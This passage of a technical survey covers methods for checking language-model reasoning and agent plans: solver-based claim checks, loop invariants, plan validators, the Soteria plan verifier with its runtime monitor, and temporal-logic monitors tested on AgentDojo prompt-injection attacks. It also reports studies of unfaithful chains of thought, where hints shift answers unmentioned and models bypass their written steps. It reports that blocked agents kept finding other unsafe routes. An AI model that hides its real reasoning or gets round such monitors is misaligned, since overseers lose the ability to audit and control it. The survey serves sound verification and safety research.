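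Z3 then tests each claim against the context with the two queries described earlier, and VERGE also tests whether the claims are compatible with one another. "She buys three chairs" and "she buys the lamp" each fit the buyer's 100-dollar budget, but the chairs and lamp together cost 105 dollars. An unsatisfiable core would list both claims as part of the conflict. A minimal correction subset lists claims whose removal ends the conflict, with none removed unnecessarily, so here it would contain either claim but not both.

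VERGE finds such a subset by sorting the claims by confidence and adding them to the context one at a time. It keeps each claim that is compatible with those already kept and sets the others aside for the model to revise. For 20 claims, this takes 20 solver calls, whereas trying every combination would take about a million. The result may not be the smallest possible subset, but adding any removed claim back would cause a conflict.

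One of VERGE's published examples shows how a missing premise can distort this feedback. Red, blue and green houses stand in a row, with blue immediately to the right of red and green somewhere to the left of blue. A model gives the order red, blue, green. VERGE reports that red could be first and blue second, but that green cannot be third. Red cannot be first either, because blue would then be second and green would have to share red's position. The first verdict is correct only if the formalization omits the rule that two houses can't share a position. After the model corrects the order to green, red, blue, VERGE reports that the context entails all three positions, which is true only if the formalization includes that rule.

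The following results are for GPT-OSS-120B. ZebraLogic and AR-LSAT contain puzzles about arranging things under constraints, and BBEH is a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | VERGE | Solver for every claim | Judges for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 32.0% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| ProofWriter | 52.4% | 89.9% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 84.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 70.2% |
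| AR-LSAT | 87.8% | 91.7% | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| BBEH | 38.4% | 58.9% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.2% | 30.5% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

Splitting the claims between the solver and the judges helps on every benchmark. Sending every claim to judges lowers the score by 13.4 points on average, and on the two sets of constraint puzzles it does worse than an ordinary chain of thought. Sending every claim to the solver lowers the score by 6.1 points on average and halves it on Humanity's Last Exam. Giving the model only an unsatisfiable core as feedback, without a correction subset, lowers the score by 7.4 points.

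The gain on FOLIO is probably inflated. FOLIO questions have three possible answers, so the 32.0% baseline is no better than guessing, and it is less than half of GPT-4's chain-of-thought score in the 2023 LINC tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise from 70.4% to 87.9% is more plausible. The solver also doesn't explain all of the results. Singh and colleagues report that only about 30% of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's formalizations were syntactically valid, compared with over 90% for the larger models, yet with VERGE it scored 89.2% on FOLIO, more than the 120B model.

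### What remains when a judge has approved a link

VERGE combines its verdicts on an answer's claims into a single score. A claim that the context entails gets 1.0, one that the judges support gets 0.9, one that is merely possible gets 0.7, and a contradicted claim gets 0. The average, reduced when the scores vary widely, must reach 0.75 for the answer to pass. An answer that only judges have approved scores 0.9 and passes without any proof. An answer with 24 entailed claims and one contradicted claim would score about 0.77 by the published formula and also pass, because VERGE leaves contradicted claims out of its test of whether the claims are compatible. Singh and colleagues themselves warn that users may not know the difference between a proved claim and a judged one when both are labeled "verified".

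An average is a poor measure of a chain of reasoning because one bad step can undermine the conclusion. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) counts a chain as correct only if every step is. VeryTrace likewise rejects a chain if any check fails. If a judge approved one step and a program checked the others, the conclusion is guaranteed to follow only if the judged step holds and the translation is right.

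Probability theory can put an upper limit on the remaining doubt. In *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences* (1975), Adams and Levine define a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false, and explain that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. A judged link can be treated as one more premise. If it has a 5% chance of being false and everything else is certain, the conclusion has at most a 5% chance of being false. With ten such links the limit is 50%, and with twenty it is 100%, which is uninformative. The limit holds even if the judge's errors are correlated. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of ten links is false is about 40%.

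Applying this requires the probability that a step the judge accepted is wrong. VeryTrace's 9.7% is instead the share of faulty solutions that the whole verifier accepted.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method for estimating how doubt about early steps affects later ones. ARES goes through a chain many times. In each pass, a language model estimates the probability that the statements kept so far entail the next step, and ARES keeps the step with that probability. A step's score is the average of its estimated probabilities over all passes. On long synthetic chains, ARES was much better than earlier methods at finding errors that had spread from one step to another. On PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning errors, it did no better with GPT-4o-mini than a judge that read the whole chain.

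For a chain of ten steps, 300 passes of ARES are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every score is within 0.1 of the value that unlimited passes would give. This guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of passes. If the language model accepts a bad inference with high confidence, more passes will only measure that mistaken confidence more precisely.

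## Checking that every step preserves an invariant

Judged links give less assurance as a chain gets longer, because any of them may be wrong. If only one property of the outcome matters, a checker can avoid judging the links. For example, if a buyer must not spend more than 100 dollars, the checker only has to show that no purchase can take her over the limit, and it can ignore her reasons for each purchase. The invariant that every step must preserve is that her total spending stays within the limit.

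The method comes from research on proving programs correct. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, drew a program as a flowchart and attached a proposition to every connection between commands. For each command, one proves that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out will be true. It follows, by induction on the number of commands executed, that each proposition is true whenever the program passes its connection. Floyd expected that a machine could work out most of the propositions if a programmer supplied those for the entrances and for one connection in each innermost loop.

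Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted the method to ordinary program text. His rule for loops is that if one pass preserves a property, any number of passes will. His example is a program that divides by repeated subtraction. To divide 17 by 5, the program starts with a remainder of 17 and a quotient of 0. On each pass it subtracts 5 from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient, until the remainder is less than 5.

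| Passes | Remainder | Quotient | 5 × quotient + remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The last column never changes, because each pass takes 5 from the remainder and adds it to five times the quotient. When the loop stops, 17 therefore equals five times the quotient plus a remainder below 5, so the quotient and remainder are correct.

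### The three proof conditions

A proof by invariant has to establish three things, which University of Scranton's *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models* lists for program loops:

1. The invariant holds at the start.
2. Every permitted step preserves it.
3. It implies the property wanted.

A property can be true of every state the system reaches and still fail the second condition, because that condition also covers states the system cannot reach, if the property holds in them. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and gains 2 at each step, and we want to show that it never reaches 7. "Never 7" is true, since the counter only takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. But a step from 5 would lead to 7, so steps do not preserve the property, even though the counter never reaches 5. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls a state like 5 a counterexample to induction, because it satisfies the property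 and one step leads to a state that does not.

The solution is to prove a stronger property, "always even". It holds at 0, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd, so it meets all three conditions. A property that meets the first two is called an inductive invariant.

Another option, k-induction, is to assume that the property held in each of the last k states. If the counter cannot be negative, it can reach 7 only through 1, 3 and 5, so 7 can never follow four consecutive values other than 7. None of the first four values (0, 2, 4 and 6) is 7, which completes the proof. If negative values are possible, the path to 7 can be arbitrarily long, so no k is large enough.

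For real systems, finding an invariant that works is often the hardest part, and Su and colleagues have a language model propose candidates. In one example, a circuit adds three numbers in two orders and should get the same total each time. "The totals are equal" is true but not inductive, because the registers holding the intermediate results could in principle contain unrelated numbers. The proof works once the invariant also states that the intermediate results have equal sums. A program searches for reachable states that violate the proposed invariant and for counterexamples to induction, and returns what it finds to the model. As with proofs checked by a kernel, a bad proposal only wastes time. Su and colleagues used this method to prove that two processor designs, NERV and PicoRV32, comply with the formal specification of their instruction set, although they used substitute definitions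 for multiplication and division.

### One trace, a bounded search or a proof for all traces

The weakest check tests the invariant in every state of one recorded trace, so a pass doesn't rule out violations in other traces. *VeryTrace* does this with constraints such as `left >= 0`. In the shopping problem, each purchase is a step and the money left is the state. If the buyer acts on the faulty chain, she has 100 dollars at the start, 40 after buying the chairs and −5 after buying the lamp, so the check fails at the lamp.

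A bounded check covers every trace up to a chosen length. Suppose the shop sells only 20-dollar chairs and 45-dollar lamps, and nothing stops the buyer from overspending. Two purchases cost at most 90 dollars, so checking every sequence of up to two purchases finds no overspending. Checking up to three does, because three lamps cost 135 dollars. Su and colleagues describe bounded checking as very good at finding bugs but unable to prove a system correct unless people know how long its traces can get.

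The strongest check is a proof that the invariant holds in every trace. Suppose a buyer may buy an item only if its price is at most the money she has left. Subtracting the price cannot make the remaining money negative, so `left >= 0` holds after any number of purchases at any prices. The proof covers only permitted steps, so if a model writes a chain in which the buyer breaks the rule, someone still has to notice that the step was not permitted.

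None of these checks shows that a step is true. In the chain with the 70-dollar chairs, the money left goes from 100 to 30, which satisfies `left >= 0`. A stronger invariant, that the money left plus the prices of everything bought equals 100, would expose the error, since 30 plus the chairs' actual price of 60 is 90. But both invariants would accept a chain in which the buyer needs three chairs and buys only one. The checks also depend on what the state includes. If the shop charges 15 dollars for delivery and the state omits it, the checker records 40 dollars after the chairs when the buyer really has 25, and would accept a step in which she buys a 30-dollar rug.

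An invariant also doesn't show that a process will finish. If Hoare's program divides by 0, it subtracts 0 forever and preserves its invariant on every pass. Hoare's theorem still holds in this case only because it describes what the result will be if the program stops. Floyd proves that a program stops by finding a quantity that gets smaller with every command and cannot decrease forever.

### External checkers for a model's plans

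A plan has a goal as well as rules, so a checker can also detect when the plan is incomplete. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models cannot plan reliably or check their own plans. They proposed having the model suggest plans and sound external programs test them.

Researchers in automated planning describe each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must be true before the action happens. For example, a truck must be in London with a package on board before it can unload the package there. A program called VAL can go through a plan one action at a time, checking that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state satisfies the goal. If the plan fails, the model that wrote it receives the errors and tries again. With up to 15 rounds of this feedback, models solved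 82% of problems in Blocks World, a block-stacking domain, and 70% in a delivery domain called Logistics. They solved only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with disguised names. A weak model solves fewer problems, but any plan that VAL accepts is correct according to the formal description.

Self-criticism was much less successful. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on graph-coloring problems when it checked its own solutions than with no checking, because it sometimes rejected a correct solution and ended with a wrong one.

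Frontier models can now solve many planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new tasks from eight planning domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with a 30-minute limit per task. The case for an external checker is still strong, since Gemini failed on 115 tasks and the researchers used the validator VAL to check the plans. Other models may need a checker even more. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that four models failed on most problems that needed only 2 to 30 actions. The most common failure was an action whose preconditions did not hold, and agents that could have inspected the state first often did not. The paper advises developers to block such actions with a validator.

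VAL checks one plan for one task. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, instead had GPT-5.6-Sol write a Lean program that produces a plan for every task in a domain, along with a proof that each plan can be carried out and reaches the goal. In their running example, a man walks along a one-way path to a gate, where he must tighten some nuts using spanners that each work only once. Picking up every spanner on the way is a good strategy, but it can succeed only if there are enough spanners. People therefore have to supply constraints that define which tasks the program should solve, as well as invariants of the state. Lean's kernel accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 domains. Earlier systems had written programs that solved every test task in many domains, but experts had to check by hand whether those programs would always succeed.

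### How Soteria verifies an agent's plan

AI agents that use software tools often need plans with branches, because the right action depends on what a tool returns. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write such a plan as a graph. Each transition between states makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can take the transition. In one example, an airline customer wants to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if that was at most 24 hours ago. Otherwise the plan ends with a refusal.

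Before any of this, people and a language model write a contract for each tool, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. They also formalize the company's policies. Soteria then works out a formula for each state that describes everything the plan can rely on there. The formulas are much like Floyd's propositions. When the plan is about to cancel, for instance, the formula includes the results of the two earlier calls and `hrs <= 24`. From these formulas Soteria generates verification conditions for Dafny, a program verifier that uses an SMT solver:

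- **Tool preconditions.** The formula and the guard must entail the precondition of the tool that the plan calls next.
- **Reachability.** The formula for each state before the end must be satisfiable. Otherwise the plan contains a branch that can never run.
- **Progress.** The formula must entail that at least one guard is true. The guards `hrs <= 24` and `hrs > 24` cover every case. With `hrs < 24` in place of the first, the plan would get stuck at exactly 24 hours.
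- **Policy.** Every path through the plan must obey the policies. To test this, the encoding includes a log of the relevant tool calls, with their order, inputs and results.

He and colleagues treat reachability as part of progress, but the two can fail separately. The cancellation plan passes the progress test but fails the policy test, because the airline requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not already taken any of the flights and the plan has no call to do so. Dafny reports the error before the agent uses any tools, and the model then repairs the plan, with up to eight retries. Soteria also rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, so Dafny never needs a loop invariant, but the agent cannot use such loops.

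The language model that carries out a verified plan may depart from it, so Soteria has a second program, a monitor, that checks each proposed tool call against the contracts and policies and blocks any call that would violate them. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan to find an alternative.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. Each cell below shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, for the best of four alternatives and for Soteria. The alternatives included an agent with no safeguards.

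| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria's monitor blocks any call that would break the rules the researchers used to count violations, so it is unsurprising that agents using Soteria broke none. Verifying the plan alone prevented few violations. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke 13 rules with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified one, 12 after the researchers added a library of reusable sub-plans, and none once they added the monitor. The corresponding figures for Gemini were 27, 24, 22 and 0.

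The plan may still matter for finishing the job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes a study of tool-using agents in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this is a single study and needs replication. The result fits the argument that a blocked agent needs an alternative, but He and colleagues added the monitor last in their experiment, so their figures do not show how the monitor would have performed without a verified plan.

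Enforcing the rules may also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks with no safeguards, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%. Whether this result is an improvement depends on how harmful the violations were.

The guarantee also assumes that the contracts describe the tools accurately. If a tool returns something its contract rules out, Soteria stops the agent, because the verification can no longer be trusted. Writing and checking the policies took a few hours for each benchmark, and the researchers corrected some policies while auditing the results.

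### Invariants that several agents share

When several agents work at once, they can together break a rule that each one, as far as it knows, is obeying. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars. If one spends 45,000 dollars and the other spends 60,000 at the same time, without knowing about each other, each purchase is within the budget but the total is 105,000. Database researchers call this problem write skew.

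The conflict can be less obvious than one over a sum of money. Sterling designs software for medical billing in Arizona, where the number of detailed drug tests the state will pay for depends on how long a patient has been abstinent. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days tests negative on a detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a simpler test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test the same day. A billing agent with the old record would approve it, because the patient was entitled to three detailed tests in 90 days. But the positive result has moved the patient into a group entitled to only one every seven days, so the state won't pay for a detailed test three days after the last one.

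Sterling distinguishes local invariants, which concern only the data one agent works with, from cross-cutting ones, which involve the data of at least two. An agent can enforce a local invariant itself. To enforce cross-cutting invariants, Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, lets agents only propose changes. A central program with access to the whole state checks each proposal and carries it out only if all the invariants would still hold. With the common budget, it would accept the purchase proposed first and reject the other.

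Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose. The theorem covers proposals that result from hallucination or a deliberate attack. It does not protect against a badly specified invariant, which the program would enforce just as strictly. It also does not guarantee that the work gets done.

### How often general rules flag harmless runs

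Many safety rules for agents are about order, such as a rule that someone must approve a deletion before it happens. These rules can also be invariants if the state includes the history of the run. The invariant in this example is that every deletion so far has an earlier approval. A few general rules of this kind that could be used for every agent would be convenient.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tested this idea on recorded runs. Its five rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. They require approval before an agent destroys something, turns off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings. A monitoring program then checked the recordings one trace at a time, which is the weakest of the three kinds of check.

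In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks carried out through GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%. In R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, they flagged 44 of 270 safe records (16.3%) and only 71 of 301 unsafe ones (23.6%). Most of the unsafe records involved problems like bad advice or leaked private information, which rules about the order of actions cannot detect.

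The rules raised false alarms on AgentDojo because the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action, even though legitimate tasks also involve sending email and moving money. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

More specific rules did better. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule about moving money with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's earlier records. On the banking tasks, this change reduced false alarms from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, and the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email, which flags recipients who are not among the user's known contacts, reduced false alarms from 7 of 46 to 5 and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. These samples are small, but across 700 harmless banking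 runs by many models, the more specific rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because it flags only a subset of what the general rule flags.

Even the improved banking rule would interrupt about a quarter of the harmless runs. That is too many for automatic blocking, though a person could use the alarms to decide which runs to review. The general rules might do better with agents that ask for permission. τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark whose policies require confirmation before any change. In recordings from it, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs. They did not measure detection there because τ-bench does not include attacks.

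## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

The checks so far examine what a model wrote or did. If its steps lead validly from true premises to the answer, the answer is right, however the model found it. But people also read a chain of thought to learn why a model gave its answer and how it would behave in a slightly different case. A valid chain is evidence of this only if the answer depends on the steps. A model might have memorized the answer "no" to the lamp problem during training and written the sound chain only because the prompt asked for steps. Every step would pass the checks, but a reader could not infer from them that the model would change its answer if the lamp cost 35 dollars.

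In 2023 two groups of researchers tested this concern. Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. As Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, recount, such hints shift a model's answers even when its chain of thought never mentions them. The order of the answer options could also influence the reasoning, according to Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*

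In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

In another experiment, a language model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning chain, and the tested model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an answer option, and chose 4.67%. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their chains than smaller ones. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model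 relies more on its steps when it cannot do the task without them.

### Changing one step on purpose

In these experiments, called interventions, the experimenter changes a step to see what changes afterwards. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) describes them in Judea Pearl's notation for causal questions. Let q be the question, s₁, s₂ and s₃ the steps, and a the answer. Then do(s₂ = s₂′) means that the experimenter replaces the second step with s₂′, whatever the model would have written there.

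Watching ordinary chains is not enough because the question influences both the steps and the answer. "40 dollars remain" and "she cannot buy the lamp" would appear together even if the model worked out each one separately. To find out whether the first affects the second, an experimenter can take the sound chain and apply

do(s₂ = "50 dollars remain")

The model then continues from the edited step. If its answer depends on that step, it should now conclude that the buyer can afford the lamp, since 45 is less than 50. If it works directly from the question, it should still answer no. The experimenter has to delete the old third step, which would otherwise give the model the original conclusion. The edit must also be large enough to change the conclusion. With 42 dollars left, the lamp is still too expensive, so an unchanged answer would not show whether the model used the edited step.

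Even when the edit is good, a model may recompute 100 minus 60 and correct the "50" to 40. When Khanzadeh forced an agent to begin by denying that humans cause climate change, its final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh takes such results as proof that the written reasoning is theatre, but also found that agents often detected the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original view. An agent that rejects a false step has read it, so the unchanged answer shows only that the false step did not decide the outcome.

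Wang and colleagues define the two extremes precisely and study them in very small models. Their models learn chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in which numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. If the experimenter changes the middle step to 20 − 19, a perfect stepwise reasoner answers 1 because it uses only that step, while a perfect skip-step reasoner still answers 96 because it uses only the original expression. Both give the same answers on unedited chains, so a consistency check cannot distinguish them.

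When the training data contained no errors, the models learned to use the middle step, although skipping it would have fitted the data equally well. The researchers think this is because one operation is simpler to learn than two. When they corrupted enough of the middle steps in the training data, the models learned to skip them. Errors in training data may also lead large language models to write steps they don't use, but the experiments cover only small networks trained on short arithmetic expressions.

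### Tasks in which the steps fix the answer

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks in which the model first writes a structured set of steps, and a fixed function C determines the answer from them, so every edit to the steps has exactly one correct consequence.

| Benchmark | What the model writes first | How this fixes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A true-or-false checklist for a student's chemistry answer | The grade is the number of items marked true |
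| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | They decide whether the claim is supported or refuted |
| TabFact | A query about a table | Running the query gives true or false |
| CRUXEval | The value of each variable as a short program runs | The values determine the program's output |

One program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, so a model that follows it should answer 14. They keep the original question, present the edited steps as the model's own, and have the model write the final answer immediately so it can't recalculate in writing. If the model's original steps were wrong, they substitute the correct ones instead.

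Let mᵢ be the steps the model wrote for problem i and yᵢ its answer. An asterisk marks the edited steps and the answer that the model gives after reading them. The two measures are:

```
F_ID     = (1/N) Σ 1[ C(mᵢ) = yᵢ ]
F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[ C(mᵢ) = yᵢ  and  C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ* ]
```

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so F_ID is the share of problems on which the answer agrees with the model's own steps, and F_Strong is the share on which it agrees both before and after the edit. If F_Strong is much lower than F_ID, many answers agreed with the steps without depending on them as they should.

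Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models from four families. The average drop was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks and smaller on TabFact, where many answers did not match the model's own query even before the edit. The table shows F_ID followed by F_Strong for four of the models.

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.58 → 0.22 | 0.72 → 0.41 | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
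| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.43 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.74 → 0.16 |

Qwen3-235B fell from 0.74 to 0.16 on code traces, the largest drop in the study. It gave the output implied by the edited trace on only 17% of the problems, while the smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did so on 26%. The large model probably worked out the output from the program itself, whatever the trace contained. It is unlikely that it was unable to follow the trace, since it was much better than the small model at producing outputs that matched its own traces. In chemistry grading, by contrast, the checklist defines the grade, and most of the larger models followed edits to it fairly well.

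The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers could test corrections only on problems where the model's first attempt at the steps had failed, and those problems were probably harder for it.

### Giving the last calculation to a tool

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass their steps to a tool, which applied C and returned the result, instead of giving the final answer themselves. For a chemistry answer, for example, the model sent the list of trues and falses and the tool counted the trues. In most cases the gap between the two measures fell below 0.03. The main exceptions were small models on RiceChem, such as Gemma-2 2B, which still had a gap of 0.26.

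With the tool, the model no longer has to add up the checklist or run the last lines of a program, so it cannot fail by miscalculating. It also cannot substitute an answer that it worked out from the question, because the tool's result counts as its answer. It only has to copy the edited steps into the tool call. The researchers conclude that the gap is largely computational, but on code traces they attribute it to models actively bypassing the steps. The tool experiment alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a high score with the tool is not evidence that the model would follow its steps when answering on its own.

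The method is still useful for building systems, because it makes the answer depend on the steps by construction. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) takes it further by training models to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations, which a program runs to get the answer. A model could still guess the answer first and write a graph that produces it, but the researchers report that their trained models tended to derive answers from the graph.

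Changing the instructions helped less consistently. The standard prompt does not warn the model that someone may have edited the steps, so the model could reasonably treat a conflict between the steps and the question as a mistake. When Somov and colleagues told the models to treat the steps as the ultimate truth, Qwen3 32B's F_Strong on AVeriTeC rose from 0.50 to 0.76, but Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.10 to 0.01. On code traces, the instruction made almost no difference to Qwen3-235B.

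The researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning mode to make the comparison with other model families fair, so the results describe models that write a short, prescribed set of steps and then answer. Frontier models usually reason at much greater length, and this experiment can't show how much they depend on their written steps. They may depend on them more than the tested models do, because they do work in the text that they could not do internally, or less, because they are more capable.

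### Changing the activations instead of the text

When a sentence in the reasoning is edited, the model may react to the contradiction this creates as well as to the new content. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) avoids this problem by using activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged and alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each piece of text at each layer.

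Their problems are chains of lookups among invented names, so the model cannot recall the answers from training. A two-step problem might include these facts:

- The guard of Mivo is Tasp.
- The friend of Tasp is Orrel.
- The friend of Dunt is Kesh.

The researchers ask the model to name the friend of the guard of Mivo. The model writes "Tasp" as its first step and answers "Orrel". In a second run, the researchers change the first fact so that the guard is Dunt, and record the activations where the model writes "Dunt" as its first step. They then go back to the original run and replace the activations at "Tasp" with the recorded ones. The text still contains "Tasp", but if the model uses what it has stored at that step, it should now answer "Kesh", the name of Dunt's friend.

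Having a predicted answer makes this a strict test. Damaging a network at random can easily change its output, but it is unlikely to produce "Kesh". The researchers patched one layer at a time. At layer 8 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, 76.9% of the patches moved the answer to the predicted target. They compared this with four controls:

- **Random position.** Putting the same activations somewhere other than the step produced the target about 11% of the time.
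- **Prompt fact.** Patching the fact in the question, and letting the model write all its steps again, produced the target 83% of the time. This gives a rough ceiling for the method.
- **After the answer.** Patching once the model had already answered never changed the answer, as expected.
- **Shuffled target.** Patching in a name from another problem, which did not appear in the current facts, made the model answer with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases.

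The effect disappeared by layer 20, presumably because the model had already read the step by then.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the text of the same steps and had the model continue, which produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Of the matched cases, 111 succeeded only with the text edit and 14 only with the patch. The gap between the two methods was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points with two lookups, and shrank to 6.6 points with six. The researchers conclude that text edits overstate causal faithfulness and recommend treating these scores as upper bounds.

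That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A patch at layer 8 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later words can still pick up some information about "Tasp" from them, whereas a text edit replaces it at every layer. Some of the difference may come from an incomplete patch, especially since even the prompt-fact control reached only 83%. Also, a model that changes its answer after processing an edited step does depend on the written text, which is what someone reading the chain wants to know.

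The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended on its steps less than the 4B model did. Its rate fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six, while the 4B model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Lanham and colleagues found the opposite, with larger models depending less on their chains, but the two small models tested here are too few to establish a trend. The researchers could use only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 120 of 250 for the smaller model, so its figure for six lookups probably rests on few problems. Invented lookups are also much simpler than ordinary mathematics or code.

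### How strongly the model depends on each step

A step can influence a model without changing its final answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures confidence, defined as the correct answer's raw score minus that of the highest-scoring alternative. The researchers corrupt a step and calculate the percentage by which this lead shrinks. A fall from 4 to 1 gives 75, and a rise from 4 to 6 gives −50.

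On logic puzzles from a benchmark called PrOntoQA, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.3 on this measure. Gemma-2-9B got 99% of the answers right but averaged −52.5, which means that corrupting its reasoning made it more confident. Because the researchers delete every step after the corrupted one, part of any loss of confidence may come from the missing steps rather than the error.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, ask a different question, whether the model depends on the same earlier steps that its text gives as support. Neither declared premises nor an unsatisfiable core can reveal which steps the model relied on. Here a language model first draws a graph of which earlier steps each step needs. The researchers then measure how much the tested model's predictions change when it can see different sets of earlier steps. They divide the result into two parts:

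- D₂ is the dependence on the steps that the graph gives as support.
- D₁ is any further dependence on other earlier steps, once the supporting steps are available.

The unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). In the sound chain, the conclusion about the lamp needs the question and the step "40 dollars remain". If removing the earlier step "the chairs cost 60 dollars" still changed the model's prediction of the conclusion, that change would count towards D₁.

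To test the score, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, told it that an expert considered the answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness score for the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that require combining facts from several passages. When the researchers secretly supplied an outline of the reasoning, the score for the whole chain rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on the multi-passage questions, but by only about one percentage point on MATH. The score rose as expected in these tests, though often only slightly.

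The model tended to be less certain of answers with higher scores. The scores had no consistent relationship with whether the answers were right, so they would be of little use for finding errors. They also depend on the language model that draws the graph. If that model misses a real connection between two steps, a dependence that is visible in the written steps will look hidden.

### Finding errors in the computation behind a step

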